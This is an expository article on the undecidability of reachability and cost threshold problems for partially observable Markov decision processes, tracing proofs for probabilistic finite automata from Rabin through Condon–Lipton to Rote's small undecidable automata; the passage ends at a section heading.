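# Deciding whether a partially observable system can reach a goal within a cost threshold: what cannot be computed and how guarantees are obtained

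## The question, and the model it is asked of

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a random environment without seeing the environment's full state. The model comes from operations research and dates from the 1960s. Its uses include robot navigation with noisy sensors, medical treatment under an uncertain diagnosis, and dialogue systems that must work out what a speaker wants (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*). In security work, the agent is often an intruder who knows only what its own probes reveal.

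The question is whether the best result any policy can achieve in a POMDP meets a given threshold, when the agent is trying to reach a goal and has no time limit. The result may be an expected cost, an expected reward, or the probability of ever reaching the goal. An algorithm can answer the question when the agent can see the state. When the agent cannot, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), this is true even for models with a single observation and a threshold fixed in advance.

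### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in.

In a POMDP, the agent lacks that knowledge and receives observations instead. The set of observations is finite, and after action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$. Papers on verification often use a simpler convention in which each state has one fixed observation, such as a colour, which several states may share. This loses no generality, since the general form can be converted into the simpler one with a polynomial increase in the number of states, as Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) note in *Under-Approximating Expected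 Total Rewards in POMDPs*.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history, meaning all the actions and observations so far. It may be randomized, but it cannot use the hidden state. A policy with a fixed, finite number of memory states is called a finite-state controller.

This small example, constructed for this text, is based on the "tiger problem" in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). In that problem, an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger.

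> *Two doors.* A goal lies behind the left door or the right door, each with probability ½. Looking costs 1 and yields a signal, "left" or "right", that is correct with probability 0.85. Opening the correct door costs 1 and ends the run. Opening the wrong door costs 5, and the goal is then placed at random again, with the same probabilities.

The agent has three actions (look, open left, open right), and the hidden part of the state is the goal's position. After opening the wrong door, the agent knows it failed because the run continues, but it knows nothing about the goal's new position.

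### What "best" means

The agent pays for every step until the first visit to a goal state. With $t_G$ for the time of that visit and $c(s,a)$ for the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, the value of a cost problem is

$$V = \inf_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{t<t_G} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all policies. If a run never reaches the goal, the sum goes on forever. There is no step limit and later costs count in full, a setting that the literature calls an indefinite horizon. For rewards, a supremum replaces the infimum. Bork and colleagues require all rewards in a model to share one sign, so that the total always has a definite value (possibly an infinite one), and they turn minimisation into maximisation by negating every reward.

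The probability of reaching a goal is a special case of expected total reward. If every transition that enters the goal has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, a run earns 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal. Waiting has no cost in a reachability problem, whereas every step in the two-door problem costs at least 1.

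The value is defined as a supremum or an infimum because there may be no best policy in the family being considered. The 2022 paper by Bork and colleagues gives an example with three states, two of which produce the same observation. A policy that takes one action $n$ times and then switches to the other has an expected reward of $1-(1/2)^n$, which increases with $n$ towards the value, 1.

The threshold problem is to decide, given a POMDP, a goal and a number $\lambda$, which side of $\lambda$ the value lies on. The approximation problem is weaker: it is to compute a number within a given tolerance of the value.

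### One good policy, or no bad one

Two kinds of people put this question, and they need different answers from it.

A designer needs only one policy that meets the requirement. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a grid of twelve cells that sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The robot must avoid certain cells forever with probability above 0.7. It can do this by moving right three times and then shuttling up and down between two safe cells, since all three moves succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A policy given as a finite-state controller is easy to check. Together with the POMDP, it forms a finite Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it, and the safety probability of such a chain can be computed in polynomial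 time.

A verifier has the opposite task. The policies now represent everything an attacker might try, and the verifier must show that none of them does too well. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intruder heading for a location with critical information. The requirement might be that every policy reaches the bad states with probability below 0.1, which cannot be proved by finding a single policy. An analyst could ignore the partial observability and assume that the attacker sees everything, but the result is often far too pessimistic. The paper illustrates this with the game of Mastermind, which is trivial for a player who already knows the secret code.

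Their running example, with nine states and five observations, shows how much the attacker's information and memory matter:

- A policy that sees the state reaches the target with probability 1.
- The best policy that reacts only to the current observation manages 37/64, about 0.58.
- A policy that also remembers whether the first step is over gets to about 0.64.
- Some policy achieves 0.65, and none achieves 0.7.

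Suppose the target is a failure whose probability must stay below 0.7. The system meets this requirement, but an analysis that assumes the state is visible would reject it. If the limit were 0.6 instead, the system would violate it, but a verifier who tried only memoryless attackers would pass the system. This supports the view of Bork and colleagues that small memory limits are often reasonable for a policy intended for use but usually inappropriate for an adversary.

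The designer and the verifier ask about the same number, because if some policy exceeds $\lambda$, then not all policies stay at or below it. But the evidence for their answers differs. The designer's "yes" comes with an object that a third party can check, while the verifier's "no" is a statement about infinitely many policies.

### Why not discount?

Much of the practical work on POMDPs avoids the indefinite horizon by discounting. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. This makes computation much easier because rewards after many steps hardly matter, so an algorithm can look ahead a finite number of steps and bound the error. For money or fuel, the user may even want this weighting.

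Discounting is an odd choice for safety. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a discounted sum equals the expected reward in a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a common setting, the calculation in effect assumes a 5% chance at each step that the run ends harmlessly. Suppose an intruder spends fifty steps on preparation and then gets in with probability ½. Since $0.95^{50}$ is about 0.077, the discounted figure is about 0.04, and a limit of 0.1 would appear to hold even though the intruder gets in half the time.

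Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) state in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that discounting can understate the probability of reaching the goal. If the best policy needs $n$ steps to reach the goal with probability $p$, the discounted value can be as low as $\gamma^n p$, which is almost zero for large $n$. Worse for a verifier, the upper bound that a discounted algorithm returns applies only to the discounted value, so the true probability may exceed it. A step limit has a similar defect because it excludes any failure that occurs after the limit.

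Chakraborty and colleagues attach a penalty of 1 to the first unsafe step and show that, for each policy, the discounted result tends to the true safety probability as $\gamma$ tends to 1. But how close $\gamma$ must be to 1 for a good approximation depends on the model. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove that when a learner does not know the transition probabilities, no sampling-based translation of reachability or safety into discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Their result is about MDPs, so the problem arises even when the state is fully observable.

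### If the agent could see

For an MDP the threshold problem has an efficient solution. Assume that all costs are positive and that from every state some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 (or "almost surely"). Give each state $s$ an unknown $x_s$, set $x_s = 0$ at the goal, and make the sum of the $x_s$ as large as possible subject to

$$x_s \;\le\; c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{s'} \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

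A linear program with one unknown per state and one inequality per state-action pair gives the least expected cost of reaching a goal from each state. *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (2009) observes that this cost can therefore be computed in polynomial time, since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. A similar program gives the largest probability of reaching a goal.

In the two-door problem with glass doors, the inequality for opening the correct door is $x \le 1$, and the inequalities for looking and for opening the wrong door do not constrain $x$ further. The value is 1, achieved by walking to the goal and opening the door.

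In practice, linear programming often performs worse than other methods once a system has more than a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The usual substitute is value iteration, which starts from a rough guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the inequality. Until about a decade before that paper, popular tools ran value iteration for reachability without a sound rule for when to stop, so they gave only lower bounds on the true probability. Even when the exact answer can be computed, a tool's result may therefore come with a weaker guarantee than it appears to.

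### Beliefs

Without sight of the state, the agent can still keep track of how likely each state is. A belief $b$ is the probability distribution over states implied by the history so far, and the set of states to which it gives positive probability is the belief support. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. To get to $s'$, the system must have been in some state $s$ and moved from there, which has probability $\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$. Weight this by the chance that $s'$ produces $o$, and divide by the total probability of seeing $o$, as Bayes' rule requires:

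$$b_{a,o}(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

At the two doors the agent starts at ½. After one look that says "left", the two numerators are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the belief in "left" is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. A second "left" raises it to 0.7225/0.745, about 0.97. A "right" at that stage would instead have cancelled the first signal and returned the belief to exactly ½. In general only the lead matters, meaning the number of signals for one side minus the number for the other. With a lead of $k$ the belief in the favoured side is

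$$\frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}.$$

That is an instance of a general fact. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, no further detail of the past says anything more about the present state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observable process whose states are beliefs, the belief MDP. From belief $b$, action $a$ leads to $b_{a,o}$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ and costs the average $c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)$. Outside the goal, its value satisfies

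$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[\, c(b,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o}) \Big],$$

and the value at the initial belief is the value of the POMDP.

The belief MDP usually can't be solved by linear programming because it has infinitely many states, and the program would need an unknown for each one. There are uncountably many beliefs, and even those that a run can reach may be infinite in number. In the two-door problem, each larger lead in signals for one door gives a new belief (0.85, then about 0.970, then about 0.995, and so on), and no number of signals produces certainty.

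An agent may also need its full history, because a signal of "left" should be interpreted differently after three earlier signals for the left than after three for the right. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation wastes this information. In the tiger problem, opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100 and listening is right with probability 0.85. The best discounted policy for an agent that starts with no information is to listen until one side has been signalled two more times than the other. If the probability falls to 0.65, the required lead rises to five. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general limit, computed from the size of the problem, on the memory that an optimal policy might need. For an indefinite horizon, the best results may require the entire unbounded history, which Bork and colleagues give as the intuition behind undecidability.

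### Three policies for two doors

In the two-door problem, a wrong door returns the agent to its initial belief, so a single equation gives the expected cost $C$ of any policy that then starts again.

Guessing at once succeeds half the time:

$$C = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\,(5 + C), \quad\text{so}\quad C = 6.$$

Looking once and opening the door that the signal names gives

$$C = 1 + 0.85\cdot 1 + 0.15\,(5 + C), \quad\text{so}\quad C = \frac{2.6}{0.85} = \frac{52}{17} \approx 3.06.$$

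The third policy waits for a lead of two signals. Take the looks in pairs. A pair agrees with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and otherwise the two signals cancel and the agent is back where it began. It therefore needs 2/0.745 looks on average, about 2.68, and then opens the correct door with probability of about 0.97. Hence

$$C \approx 2.68 + 0.97\cdot 1 + 0.03\,(5 + C), \quad\text{so}\quad C \approx 3.92.$$

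Extra caution lowers the cost in the tiger problem, where a mistake costs 100, but not here, where a mistake costs 5. One look cuts the cost nearly in half, but insisting on a lead of two adds almost 0.9 to it.

The threshold problem asks whether some policy has an expected cost of at most 3. The best of the three policies above exceeds that by 1/17, but there are infinitely many others. The agent might demand a lead of two on its first attempt and accept a single signal later, decide whether to look again by tossing a coin, or follow a rule too irregular to describe in a sentence. Trying more policies might turn up one that meets the threshold, but no number of failures would prove that none does. The lower bound that settles the question is covered with the results on positive costs, from 2014 onwards.

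### Which bound settles which verdict

An unknown value can be bracketed by an under-approximation, which some policy achieves or improves on, and an over-approximation, which no policy can improve on. The terms describe how well the agent performs, and a lower cost is better, so an over-approximation is a lower bound on the cost.

| Question | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
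| Does the best reward or probability exceed λ? | A lower bound on the value. Above λ, it proves "yes". | An upper bound on the value. At or below λ, it proves "no". |
| Is the least cost at most λ? | An upper bound on the value. At or below λ, it proves "yes". | A lower bound on the value. Above λ, it proves "no". |

Any policy whose performance can be computed gives an under-approximation, so a designer produces under-approximations while searching for a policy. For a verifier, a policy that breaks the limit is an attack and serves as a counterexample. Proving that no policy breaks the limit requires an over-approximation. The simplest one lets the agent see the state, since extra information can never hurt the agent, and the linear program above computes it.

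For the two doors, the glass-door value of 1 is an over-approximation and 52/17 (about 3.06) is an under-approximation. Therefore, a policy with expected cost at most 3.1 exists, and none has expected cost 0.9. The two bounds don't settle the threshold 3, which lies between them.

Longer computation is guaranteed to close such a gap only when the answer is "yes". Suppose that some policy reaches a goal with probability strictly above $\lambda$. Then its probability of arriving within $n$ steps already exceeds $\lambda$ for some finite $n$, because that probability climbs towards the total as $n$ grows. For each $n$ there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and randomization does not improve the best probability achievable in a fixed number of steps. An algorithm can therefore try all the deterministic policies for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and it will find one that exceeds $\lambda$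 if any policy does. This makes the problem semi-decidable, meaning that the algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no", which is the answer a verifier needs to clear the system.

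## Automata that flip coins: the first undecidability proofs, 1963 to 1989

A search through ever longer policies may never end when the answer is "no", and a 1969 theorem about automata shows that no algorithm can overcome this weakness. The theorem concerns the simplest partially observable systems, in which the agent observes nothing.

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. Some states are accepting, and the probability that the automaton accepts a word is the probability that it ends in one of them. In POMDP terms, the letters are actions. An agent without observations has nothing to react to, so a policy is just a word chosen in advance, as Fijalkow (2017) notes in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*.

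### Rabin's automata

Rabin introduced the model in *Probabilistic Automata* (1963), partly with unreliable circuits in mind, since a deterministic machine behaves randomly when one of its components occasionally fails. He chose a number $\lambda$, the cut-point, and counted a word as accepted if its acceptance probability is strictly above $\lambda$. The accepted words form the automaton's language.

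A two-state automaton that Rabin credits to E. F. Moore can store a number to any precision as a probability. Its states are 0 and 1, and it starts in 0. For each letter of a word of zeros and ones, it flips a fair coin. On heads it moves to the state named by the letter, and on tails it stays put. The last letter therefore fixes the final state with probability ½, the letter before it with probability ¼, and so on. After the word 011, the automaton is in state 1 with probability ½ + ¼ = 0.75, which in binary is 0.110, the word written backwards after the point. Each cut-point gives a different language for this automaton, so there are uncountably many such languages. Deterministic finite automata recognise only countably many languages, so Rabin concluded that PFAs can do strictly more.

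He also found a condition under which the extra power disappears. A cut-point $\lambda$ is isolated if there is some $\delta > 0$ such that every word's acceptance probability differs from $\lambda$ by at least $\delta$. A deterministic automaton with at most $(1 + r/\delta)^{n-1}$ states then recognises the same language, where $n$ is the number of states of the PFA and $r$ the number of accepting ones. If a deterministic automaton with $e$ states accepts at least one word, it accepts one with fewer than $e$ letters. Anyone who knew $\delta$ could therefore find out whether the PFA accepts at least one word by testing every word shorter than the bound on the number of states. But $\delta$ does not come with the automaton, and in the 1970s Alberto Bertoni proved that no algorithm can tell whether a given cut-point is isolated.

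### The emptiness problem and its three proofs

PFA emptiness asks whether an automaton's language is empty. Write the transition probabilities for each letter as a matrix with one row and one column per state, let $\pi$ be the starting distribution, and let $f$ be a vector with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for each other state. The question is whether the given matrices include a sequence $M_1, \dots, M_m$, with repetitions allowed, such that

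$$\pi^T M_1 M_2 \cdots M_m f > \lambda.$$

Any single product is easy to compute. The difficulty is that $m$ has no upper limit.

The problem is undecidable for every fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the literature contains three proofs, whose history Rote (2024) traces in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda gave the first proof in 1969. Azaria Paz reproduced it in condensed form at the end of a 1971 monograph, with only a vague acknowledgement in the chapter's closing notes, and almost all later writers, including Fijalkow, have wrongly attributed the theorem to him. Volker Claus simplified the proof in a 1971 German textbook, crediting Nasu and Honda, and published a different proof in 1981 that researchers forgot for decades. In 2000, Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis, who did not know of Claus's 1981 paper, complained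 that the published literature held no complete proof.

Condon and Lipton (1989), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, obtained the remaining proof, which concerns emptiness, as a by-product of studying a verifier with finite memory that questions an untrustworthy prover. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, recalls that Anne Condon put the problem to him in matrix form. Given two stochastic matrices and a starting vector, the task is to decide whether some product of the matrices pushes the first coordinate above 2/3 or all products keep it below 1/3. He guessed that the problem was decidable because similar ones he had worked on were, but changed his mind after reading a 1981 paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds on automata that can move back and forth over their input.

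This section follows the Condon–Lipton proof in detail because it shows where the undecidability comes from and also rules out approximation. The steps and numbers below come from Rote's presentation.

### A computation written as a word

The proof starts from two-counter machines, which have a finite set of control states and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. At each step, the machine changes each counter by at most 1 and enters a new control state, depending on its current control state and which counters are zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given two-counter machine, started with both counters at 0, ever halts.

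A single word encodes the whole computation. It contains one block for the starting position and one for the position after each step. Each block has as many zeros as the left counter holds, then as many ones as the right counter holds, then a symbol for the control state. The marker # ends the word. For example, if a machine raises its left counter in its first step, raises both counters in its second, and then halts, its word is $q_0\;0q_1\;001q_2\,\#$.

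The aim is to build a PFA that accepts some word with high probability if the machine halts, and accepts no word with more than a small probability if it does not. Much of the checking needs no randomness. A deterministic automaton can confirm that the word has the right format, that both counters start at 0, that the control states follow the machine's rules, and that the last one is the halting state. It cannot confirm that the counter values carry over correctly from one step to the next, for instance that a block of zeros is exactly one longer than the block before it, because the blocks can have any length and the automaton's memory is finite.

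### Comparing two numbers with four coins

Freivalds had found a way to compare such numbers by flipping coins. Given a block of $i$ letters a followed by $j$ letters b, the automaton flips a coin for each letter. The a's win if all their coins come up heads and at least one of the b's coins comes up tails, and vice versa. Wins are rare, but an automaton that can reread its input can repeat the game until one side has a hundred wins. If $i = j$, the wins should be split about evenly. If the lengths differ by enough, the shorter block gets nearly all the wins. Smaller differences are caught by a small deterministic counter, which can detect any difference that is not a multiple of some fixed number.

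A PFA reads its input only once, so Condon and Lipton let the input contain the same material many times over. But nothing forces the copies to agree, so the tape can "cheat", as they put it. For example, one copy might have 10 a's and 22 b's and the next 22 a's and 10 b's. Each side would then win about half the games, and Freivalds's test would wrongly report that the numbers are equal.

Their remedy is a game in which the order does not matter. It uses four fair coins of different colours:

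- the red coin gets two flips for each a;
- the orange coin gets two flips for each b;
- the blue coin and the green coin each get one flip for every letter, whether a or b.

A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. The result is "different" if red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is. It is "same" if blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is. In all other cases the result is "undecided". The automaton also tracks $i - j$ modulo 12, and if the remainder is not 0 it returns "different" regardless of the flips.

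If $i = j$, every coin gets $2i$ flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. Suppose instead that $i \neq j$ but the remainder is 0. The numbers then differ by at least 12. Let $i$ be the smaller one. The red coin gets $2i$ flips, which is at most $i + j - 12$, while blue and green get $i + j$ each. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{red or orange lucky}] \ge \frac{1}{2^{\,i+j-12}}, \qquad \Pr[\text{blue or green lucky}] \le \frac{2}{2^{\,i+j}},$$

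and the ratio between them is at least $2^{12}/2 = 2^{11} = 2048$. Runs in which both camps have a lucky coin count as undecided. Leaving them out takes the same amount from both probabilities, which can only push the ratio further up.

With 10 a's and 22 b's, red gets 20 flips, orange 44, and blue and green 32 each. Red is lucky about once in a million runs, and blue or green about once in two billion. If the tape has 22 a's and 10 b's instead, red and orange swap roles and nothing else changes.

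The automaton can do all of this with finite memory, because it only has to remember a remainder and which coins have shown tails. Rote counts 388 states for a naive version that also checks the input's format, and he reduced this to 173. The checker rarely reaches a verdict, and when the numbers are equal, its verdict is equally likely to be "same" or "different". It is useful only because its verdicts are biased when the numbers differ.

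### From one comparison to a whole computation

A computation of $m$ steps requires $2m$ comparisons, one for each counter at each step. With small changes, the same checker can test whether a counter has gone up or down by 1. The automaton runs these checks as it reads, never more than four at a time, and combines them into a correctness test. The test returns "correct" if every check returns "same", "incorrect" if every check returns "different", and no verdict otherwise.

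The probabilities multiply because the checks use separate coins. If the word describes a valid halting computation, each check is balanced, so "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely. If a counter is wrong at any step, the check at that step favours "different" by a factor of at least $2^{11}$, and every other check is either balanced or also favours "different". "Incorrect" is therefore at least $2^{11}$ times as likely as "correct", even if there is only one error in a million steps.

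Verdicts are now even rarer, so the word must contain a great many copies of the computation. The automaton accepts as soon as one copy gets the verdict "correct", and rejects after ten verdicts of "incorrect" with no "correct" among them. It also rejects if the word ends before either happens, or if a copy fails one of the deterministic checks. Deciding on the first verdict would reject forgeries almost always, but it would accept a genuine computation only about half the time. Allowing up to ten verdicts gives a genuine computation more chances to be accepted, and the bias against forgeries is strong enough that they are still unlikely to pass.

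If the machine halts, we can feed the automaton $t$ copies of the machine's genuine computation. Ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row have probability $1/2^{10}$, less than 0.001. The probability that the word ends too early approaches 0 as $t$ grows, so for large enough $t$ the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99.

Suppose that the machine never halts. Every copy on the tape must then be a forgery, though not necessarily the same one each time. Each verdict is "incorrect" with probability at least $2^{11}/(2^{11}+1)$, so ten of them come before any "correct" with probability at least

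$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2^{11}+1}\Big)^{10} \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{2000}\Big)^{10} \approx 0.995.$$

A word that ends early also leads to rejection. No word at all has an acceptance probability above 0.01.

An algorithm for PFA emptiness with cut-point ½ could decide whether any two-counter machine halts, by constructing the corresponding automaton and checking whether its language is empty. Since that halting problem is undecidable, so is emptiness. Rote shows that emptiness remains undecidable even for automata with two letters, transition probabilities of only 0, ½ and 1, a fixed starting state and a single accepting state.

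### How long the words get

The number of copies is easy to estimate. After $m$ steps no counter exceeds $m$, and Rote takes the probability of "same" in a single comparison to be roughly $2^{-m}$, which fits counters that average about $m/2$. All $2m$ comparisons agree on "same" with probability of about $(2^{-m})^{2m} = 4^{-m^2}$. To keep the risk of running out of copies below 0.009, $t$ must satisfy

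$$\big(1 - 4^{-m^2}\big)^t \le 0.009, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx 5\cdot 4^{m^2}.$$

A computation of three steps needs about 1.3 million copies, and one of ten steps needs about $8 \times 10^{60}$. Simulating a Turing machine with two counters takes far more steps than running the machine itself, and according to Rote, the number of copies grows triply exponentially with the machine's running time.

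These numbers matter less than the fact that no formula computed from the automaton can bound the length of the shortest accepted word. With such a bound, an algorithm could decide the problem by trying all words up to that length, but the problem is undecidable.

### What the gap excludes

The problem is undecidable even when the best acceptance probability is far from the cut-point. In the automata that the construction produces, this probability is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, and no algorithm can decide which.

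The gap can be made as wide as one likes. If the automaton waits for $K$ verdicts of "incorrect" instead of ten, and counts modulo $G$ instead of 12, it accepts genuine computations with probability approaching $1 - 1/2^K$ and rejects forgeries with probability at least $(1 - 1/2^{G-1})^K$. A large $K$ and a still larger $G$ bring both probabilities close to 1. It follows that no algorithm can approximate the true value with a guaranteed error smaller than ½ for every PFA, while always answering ½ guarantees an error of at most ½.

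This is consistent with Rabin's theorem on isolated cut-points, which makes emptiness easy to decide when acceptance probabilities stay a known distance away from $\lambda$. The gap here separates the best words of one automaton from the best words of another, so individual words can still have acceptance probabilities near ½. If the machine halts, a word with slightly too few copies of the computation can be one of these, and the distance that Rabin's method requires remains unknown.

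Lipton asked in 2009 whether some natural restriction on the matrices, such as requiring them to commute, would restore decidability. Emptiness remains undecidable in general for automata whose matrices all commute, even though a word's acceptance probability then depends only on how many times each letter occurs.

### The other route: Post's correspondence problem

Nasu and Honda, and later Claus, started from a puzzle about words. In Post's correspondence problem the input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same text when one strings together the left words and the right words separately. With the pairs

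$$(1,\,101),\quad (10,\,00),\quad (011,\,11)$$

the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution. The left words give 1·011·10·011 and the right words 101·11·00·11, and both spell 101110011. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary list has a solution.

Moore's automaton turns this into a question about probabilities. Each letter of a new alphabet stands for one pair. One copy of the two-state automaton processes the left words, and its acceptance probability $\varphi$ is the combined left text written after a binary point. Another copy does the same for the right words and has acceptance probability $\psi$. The words come out in reverse order, but this doesn't matter because the sequence of pairs can be reversed. Since 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number, a 1 is put after every symbol to distinguish texts that differ only in the zeros at the end. The list then has a solution exactly when some non-empty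 word makes $\varphi$ and $\psi$ equal.

To detect equality, mix three experiments. With probability ½, run both automata and accept if both accept. With probability ¼, run two independent copies of the left automaton and accept unless both accept. With the remaining ¼, do the same with the right one. The total acceptance probability is

$$\tfrac12\varphi\psi + \tfrac14(1-\varphi^2) + \tfrac14(1-\psi^2) \;=\; \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\varphi-\psi)^2,$$

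which reaches ½ only if $\varphi = \psi$. For the example, and ignoring the inserted 1s, the first pair alone gives $\varphi = 1/2$ and $\psi = 5/8$. The automaton accepts with probability ½ − 1/256, about 0.496, against exactly ½ for the true solution.

This settles the question for "at least ½". The usual definition requires a probability strictly above the cut-point, so the proof needs one more step. All probabilities for words of a given length are whole multiples of some tiny unit, and any word below the target is below it by at least one unit. Adding one unit to every word's probability therefore raises the solutions above the target and leaves every other word at or below it. In Rote's version, the resulting automaton has 15 states and cut-point ¼. Fijalkow's short proof omits this step, and Rote points out that the argument it uses instead is invalid, though the theorem is true.

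The margins here are tiny, whereas the Condon–Lipton automaton produces a wide gap. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj widened them in 2010 as part of their work on whether a PFA can come arbitrarily close to certain acceptance. In Fijalkow's account, the new automaton flips a coin and then repeatedly simulates the old one on words separated by an end marker. After heads, it accepts if all the simulated runs accept, and after tails, it rejects if all of them reject. Otherwise, it starts a new round. When the old automaton accepts some word with probability $x$, repeating that word $n$ times makes acceptance $(x/(1-x))^n$ times as likely as rejection in each round. For $x = 0.51$ and $n = 200$, the odds are already about 3,000 to 1, and enough rounds make a decision practically certain. If no word gets above ½, the odds never favour acceptance. With this wider gap, the route through Post's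 problem yields the same inapproximability result.

### The smallest known undecidable automata

The automata of Condon and Lipton are very large because they contain the control states of the machine whose halting is in question. The constructions from Post's problem can be small, and researchers beginning with Claus in 1981 have studied how small, using matrix products directly. The idea goes back to A. A. Markov, who proved in 1947 that a problem about products of integer matrices is undecidable.

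Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, has the best results so far. Rote first circulated the paper in December 2024. For each pair of words $(v, w)$, written with the two digit blocks 11 and 12, it constructs a 6 × 6 matrix $A(v,w)$ such that multiplying matrices strings words together:

$$A(v_1,w_1)\,A(v_2,w_2) = A(v_1v_2,\;w_1w_2).$$

Reading $0.v$ and $0.w$ as decimal fractions and writing $|v|$ for the number of digits in $v$, suitable vectors on the left and right extract the number

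$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2.$$

It is positive if $v = w$ and negative otherwise, because any two different texts built from these blocks differ by enough to outweigh the small first term.

These matrices must still be turned into tables of probabilities. A change of coordinates and a seventh state make every row and column sum to 1, though some entries are still negative. Rote then mixes 1% of each matrix with 99% of the matrix whose entries are all 1/7, which makes every entry positive. In a product of $m$ such matrices, every term that contains the uniform part cancels, so the extracted number is multiplied by $0.01^m$ and keeps its sign. Turning the left-hand vector into a proper starting distribution scales the number down again and adds 1/7. The resulting seven-state PFA accepts a word with probability above 1/7 exactly when the word solves Post's problem. For a solution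 of ten pairs with 40 digits on each side, the excess over 1/7 is less than $10^{-103}$.

The automaton itself can also be fixed, so that the starting distribution is the only input. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed undecidable lists of seven pairs in which every solution begins with the first pair. Vesa Halava, Tero Harju and Mika Hirvensalo noticed in 2007 that the other six pairs can stay the same across instances. Since the first pair's matrix always comes first, Rote multiplies it into the starting distribution, which leaves six fixed 7 × 7 matrices.

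The abstract, including that of the published version of August 2025, gives this automaton an alphabet of five symbols. The theorem and its proof use six matrices, one fewer than the seven pairs, so the proof supports an alphabet of six. The same paper uses five fixed matrices for a six-state variant in which each state has a value between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting. That variant also drops the last matrix, because Rote merges both ends of the product into the vectors.

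| States | Letters | What varies between instances | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | the matrices | Claus 1981, with a later improvement to Post's problem |
| 20 | 2 | the matrices | Hirvensalo 2007, with the same improvement |
| 11 | 53 | the starting distribution | Rote, 2024 |
| 7 | 4 | the matrices and the starting distribution | Rote, 2025 |
| 7 | 6 | the starting distribution | Rote, 2025 |
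| 28 | 2 | the starting distribution | Rote, 2025 |
| 6 | 5 | the payout of each state | Rote, 2025 |

The improvement in the table is Turlough Neary's 2015 proof that Post's problem is undecidable for five pairs. Rote found an error in that proof and repaired it.

The earlier proofs showed that no algorithm works for all automata, but they left open whether each automaton could have an algorithm tailored to it. The seven-state automaton rules this out. Its states, letters and probabilities are fixed, yet no algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether some word is accepted with probability greater than 1/7.

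Claus showed that emptiness is decidable for automata with two states. The question is open for ordinary accepting and rejecting automata with three to six states. Rote suspects that encoding two growing texts and testing whether they are equal takes at least six dimensions, and that an undecidability proof for five states or fewer would need a completely different idea, perhaps a geometric one.

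## The step from automata to planning, 1987 to 2003

The emptiness theorem dates from 1969 but was not applied to planning until 1999. In the meantime, researchers worked out how hard it is to solve a POMDP when the agent has a deadline.

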